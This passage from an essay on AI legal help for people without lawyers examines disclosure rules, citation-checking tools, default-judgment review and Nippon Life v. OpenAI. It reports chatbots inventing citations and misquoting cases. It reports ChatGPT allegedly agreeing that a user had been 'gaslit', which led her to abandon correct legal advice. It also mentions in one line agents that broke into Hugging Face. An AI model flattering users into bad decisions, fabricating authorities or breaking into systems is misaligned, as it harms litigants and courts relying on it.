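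The court and the opponent are better placed to prevent a missed deadline. An American summons usually gives the number of days to respond but not the date, because the days are counted from delivery, which happens after the court issues the summons. Once the plaintiff reports the delivery, the court's computer could work out the date and text it to the defendant. The opponent also knows the date but gains if the defendant misses it, so the law has to require a warning. Pennsylvania generally requires plaintiffs to send the defendant a written notice at least ten days before asking for a default judgment. The notice costs very little and can reach people who never used a chatbot.

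The user, the chatbot company, the judge and the opponent are all poorly placed to prevent bad legal strategy. The user lacks experience, and the company does not know how strong the evidence is or what the other side would accept. The judge has to stay neutral, and the opponent benefits from the mistake. A trained adviser could help, but someone would have to pay for their time. The company can at least train its chatbot not to endorse weak arguments.

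Calabresi also counted the extra harm done when one person bears a large loss alone. A tenant who loses $5,000 could lose their home, while a company could spread the same sum over millions of users. This is another reason not to leave the whole loss with litigants, although a company might recover the money by charging them for a service that is now free.

### Disclosure and certification

A disclosure rule requires people to say whether they used AI, and a certification rule requires them to confirm that they checked the result. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears unfair dismissal claims, announced that it would require both disclosure and checking from 20 October 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*. Anyone who prepares a document with AI has to check it for accuracy and relevance. If the document contains witness evidence, they also have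 to confirm that it is in the witness's own words and based on the witness's own knowledge.

Workers are the best people to check their own evidence, because nobody else knows what they remember. But a worker without legal training may be unable to tell whether a court decision is relevant to their claim.

The Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body in England and Wales, is working on rules for AI. Its *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) covers documents including written arguments, witness statements and expert reports. According to Rose's *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (2026), the council favours openness about AI in expert evidence but sees no need for disclosure in other documents if a lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. It is still considering what to do about people without lawyers.

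Disclosing AI use tells a judge which documents to check more closely, but this helps little where most self-represented people's complaints show signs of AI, as in Santa Clara County. Someone must still find the errors. Careful litigants who disclose may also do worse than those who say nothing. In New Law Journal's *AI in the dock*, the legal academic Alan Ma warns that judges are starting to discount arguments merely because they look like ChatGPT's work.

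Certification can prompt people to check, provided they know how. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, note that courts' guides for self-represented people do not mention AI or invented citations. Their example is a New Jersey guide from December 2024. They recommend explaining the risk and possible penalties and, most importantly, giving people easy ways to verify a citation.

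### The 300-page argument

In September 2026 the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal considered how the duty to check applies to someone without a lawyer. In *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others*, a man appealing against a decision to strike out his claim used ChatGPT to create a 300-page skeleton argument, according to Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure*. A skeleton argument is meant to be a concise outline of the points a party will make at the hearing.

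The judge, Marcus Pilgerstorfer KC, warned litigants in person about using AI and extended to them a duty that the High Court had described for lawyers in 2025. Under *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before they use it in their work. These sources include the government's legislation database and the National Archives' collection of judgments, which are both free, and the databases of reputable legal publishers.

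The main argument for giving everyone the same duty to check is fairness to the other side. In *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018), a man without a lawyer emailed his claim form to the defendant's lawyers just before it expired, without asking whether they accepted documents by email. The rules did not allow this, and by then it was too late to start again. The Supreme Court ruled against him by three to two. Lord Sumption reasoned that judges can make allowances in how they run a hearing, but that applying the rules less strictly to one party would disadvantage the other.

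The same reasoning applies to AI. An opponent spends as much time looking for an invented case whether a lawyer or a layperson cited it. An exemption for self-represented people would also protect anyone paid to write for them, such as the online consultant who produced Jonathan Karlen's brief in Missouri.

But a layperson may be unable to do the checking that an equal duty requires. About one in three employment tribunal cases involved a litigant in person in 2023, and the system has no legal aid, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*. Many of these people cannot hand the checking to a lawyer. In another British case, described by the law firm Foot Anstey, a litigant named Soufian admitted using ChatGPT to help prepare his appeal. His grounds of appeal cited real cases but included three quotations that did not appear in them. His skeleton argument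 also contained incorrect references and badly misrepresented some cases. He apologised promptly and explained that he was inexperienced, but the tribunal said that every litigant has a duty not to mislead the court.

Soufian could have found the false quotations with a simple search, but finding the misrepresentations would have required understanding the judgments. A rule could therefore require litigants to open every case they cite, search for every quotation and say which ones they could not find. Courts could enforce those steps equally against everyone, but penalize only people with legal training for misunderstanding a case.

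Limits on length could also reduce the amount of checking needed. Sir Colin Birss, who became head of civil justice in England and Wales in November 2026, has proposed limiting a litigant's explanation of their case to perhaps five pages, with no limit on exhibits. Rose reports that Birss thinks AI often helps people without lawyers make more relevant points. He said many of them would never see a lawyer, so the help is "better than what they had before". A five-page limit would give judges and opponents less to read and litigants fewer citations to look up. But litigants would have to choose their best points, which is hard without legal training. If they asked a chatbot to shorten a draft, it might cut the most important fact.

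Opponents have their own reasons to check. In *Grapple Law AI Claim Generators and What Respondent Solicitors Need to Know*, the British barrister McIlveen advises employers' solicitors to verify every authority that an AI-assisted claimant cites, and to warn claimants that they may have to pay the employer's costs if they behave unreasonably. Such a warning can stop a hopeless claim, but it may also frighten a claimant who has a good case.

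Litigants who want better tools for research and checking may have to pay for them. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a High Court judge allowed self-represented people who had won their case to recover the £1,488 they had spent on an AI legal research tool. Such an order helps only people who can pay in advance and then win.

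### Automatic citation checks

Courts could check citations themselves when someone files a document. A program would first look up each citation in a database to see whether the case exists and the name matches. It would then check any quotation and page number against the judgment and assess whether the case supports the argument.

Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI was in wide use. They planted errors in the text and asked the models to find them. GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the errors when it could search legal databases and the web, nearly 20 percentage points more than when it could not.

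| Error | Share GPT-5 caught with search |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a case with a different name | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the argument | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not in the case word for word | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

GPT-5 missed most of the wrong page numbers because free databases often leave out the official page numbering. It also found more than ten real mistakes that the people who wrote the briefs had missed, such as a reference to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276.

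A court also needs to know how often a checker flags correct citations. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, 64% of briefs with 20 correct citations would receive at least one false alarm. Free databases make false alarms more likely because they do not contain every genuine case. A judge should therefore not penalise anyone based on a flag alone.

The timing of the check affects who benefits. Running the program after filing saves the judge time but may expose the litigant to a penalty. If it runs before filing and shows the result only to the litigant, they can correct the mistake before it reaches the judge or the opponent. Liu and colleagues suggest screening at or before filing, and expect this would give court staff more time to help people.

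A citation checker cannot detect that a debtor's answer should have mentioned the age of the debt. It also does not help people who file no answer.

### Protecting people who never respond

In California, fewer than 9% of defendants in debt collection cases respond, according to Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*. A company that has bought the debt must still meet about a dozen requirements to win by default. It needs evidence of the amount, the date of the last payment and each change of ownership, and it must have sued within four years of that payment. California courts therefore check whether the company sued in time, a defence that defendants elsewhere usually have to raise themselves.

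Courts have little time for checking. The Los Angeles Superior Court sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year, and its research attorneys have a few minutes for each. The case files that Worledge and colleagues collected from a California court averaged about 55 pages, and trained law students took 14 minutes to review one.

The researchers audited 100 cases in which a court had granted a debt buyer a default judgment. In 37, the collector should have had to correct its papers first. In four, the amount should have been lower. Another four should not have ended in a default judgment, for reasons that included missing evidence and a debt that was too old. With only 100 cases, the true rate of judgments that the court should have refused could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. At 4%, a court that granted debt buyers 10,000 default judgments a year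 would grant 400 of them wrongly.

Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant to help court staff find these defects. It turns the scanned files into text and, for each requirement, retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages. GPT-4.1 then picks out the quotations and tables relevant to the requirement, and ordinary software discards any it cannot find in the original file. The model uses only the remaining passages to assess whether the collector has met the requirement. Staff receive its recommendation, with links to the highlighted evidence, and make the decision themselves.

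In a trial, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Those with it were 5.6% more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a long search through the file, where the assistant cut errors by up to 53%.

The students had up to ten minutes per case, more than court staff usually get, so the benefit in a busy court could be larger. But if a student ran out of time, the software counted the remaining requirements as satisfied. So part of the gain in accuracy may have come from students finishing more of the file rather than judging it better. Experienced staff may also gain less than students who had only 80 minutes of training.

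The assistant can check only what the collector has filed, and those papers may look perfect even if the debtor has already paid or never received the lawsuit. Even so, its review could protect people who are too frightened to open the court's letter, and they would not have to check anything. Worledge and colleagues expect debt buyers to use AI to file more cases, which would make this review more important.

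### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A pending US lawsuit concerns whether an AI company is responsible for the legal help its chatbot gives. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up the right to pursue it further. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. According to Nippon's allegations, as described in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), she uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and ChatGPT agreed that she had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. One filing contained a fabricated citation.

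If this account is right, the most damaging error was strategic. A lawyer had given Dela Torre correct advice, and the chatbot's answer led her to reject it. A duty to consult someone qualified would not have helped, because she had already done so.

Nippon sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026 (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding Dela Torre's abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*). In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, 2026, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*). The case was still pending in October.

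OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Nippon replies that it is suing the company, which trained the model and is responsible for its product. It also cites OpenAI's own description of the agents that broke into Hugging Face as knowing facts and acting deliberately.

Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while calling it a word predictor, but a tool can be useful without intending anything. Intent may matter less to the licensing claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*, the central question there is whether OpenAI practised law by suggesting a strategy and producing documents for court.

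The ruling may not settle that question for other companies. Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, but Nippon relies on an older law written for individuals.

Licensing is also a blunt way to deal with AI errors. Kalish recounts that in 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court said the older law protects clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". But the law forbids unlicensed people from giving any legal advice, right or wrong, so a chatbot that never made a mistake could still break it. In the Nippon case, the party invoking the law is the client's opponent, who would have had even more reason to object if ChatGPT's advice had been good.

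### Liability for errors

A law could instead let users claim compensation. When Nippon sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill to stop chatbots posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Its effect would depend on what counts as posing. A company could comply by changing a few sentences if the bill covered only chatbots that claimed to be lawyers, but extending it to any answer that only a lawyer may give would come close to banning legal advice.

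The argument for liability is that companies choose the model, its default settings and how much to test it, while users bear the losses. A company that had to pay for invented citations would have a reason to check that citations exist before showing them to users. Liu and colleagues suggest building such checks into free products and automatically switching to a stronger model for high-stakes legal questions. Both cost money, and a company gains little from them if its users cannot tell the difference.

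But full liability could end free help. If OpenAI had to cover every loss in the earlier example, it would owe the litigant 3.2 per use and receive none of the 4.8 that right answers are worth to the litigant, so refusing legal questions would be cheaper. The litigant would then lose a tool that left them better off even without compensation. OpenAI could charge a fee to cover the losses, but many people who cannot afford a lawyer could not afford the fee.

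A narrower rule would make a company pay only if it had skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it would have prevented. Many American courts use this test for negligence. A company might be liable for an invented case that a database lookup would have caught, or for a wrong deadline that a calculator would have corrected. It would not be liable merely because a settlement turned out badly. This rule would follow Calabresi's principle more closely and give companies less reason to stop answering legal questions.

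Even this rule would compensate few people. Users who never notice an error will not sue over it. Those who notice would have to prove that they would have won their original case without the error, as clients usually must when they sue a lawyer for negligence. They might have to prove this without a lawyer. A regulator could test chatbots and fine companies that skip cheap precautions without waiting for users to complain.

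### Supervised services and helpers without law degrees

Some regulators allow new kinds of legal service under supervision. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which approved companies can offer services that licensing rules would otherwise forbid. In return, the companies report on their work and any complaints, which gives the regulator evidence before it decides whether to change the rules for everyone. Users of a chatbot would not complain about errors they had not noticed, so the regulator would also need lawyers to review a random sample of conversations.

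In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England and Wales authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses a language model to help people recover small debts. Named solicitors are responsible for its work, and the firm must carry insurance. The regulator said the system would not propose case law, which removes the main source of invented citations. Garfield shows that a company can accept the duty to check and still offer a cheap service. But it serves people who are owed money, and the people they sue may have only a general chatbot, with no solicitor responsible for its answers.

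Trained non-lawyers could help with questions of strategy that software handles badly. Since 2022, Alaska has let its main legal aid organisation train and supervise community justice workers, who can give legal help in a limited range of cases. Such a worker could read a chatbot's draft and ask about a missing date.

Licensing law limits this kind of help too. Upsolve, the charity behind the free bankruptcy website, wanted to train volunteers to advise New Yorkers on how to fill in the state's form for answering a debt claim. In 2022 a federal judge ruled on free speech grounds that the state temporarily could not prosecute them for practising law without a licence. An appeals court set that order aside in September 2025 and told the judge to reconsider under a test more favourable to the state. Without the order, the volunteers risk prosecution for giving advice that debtors can get from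 ChatGPT for free.
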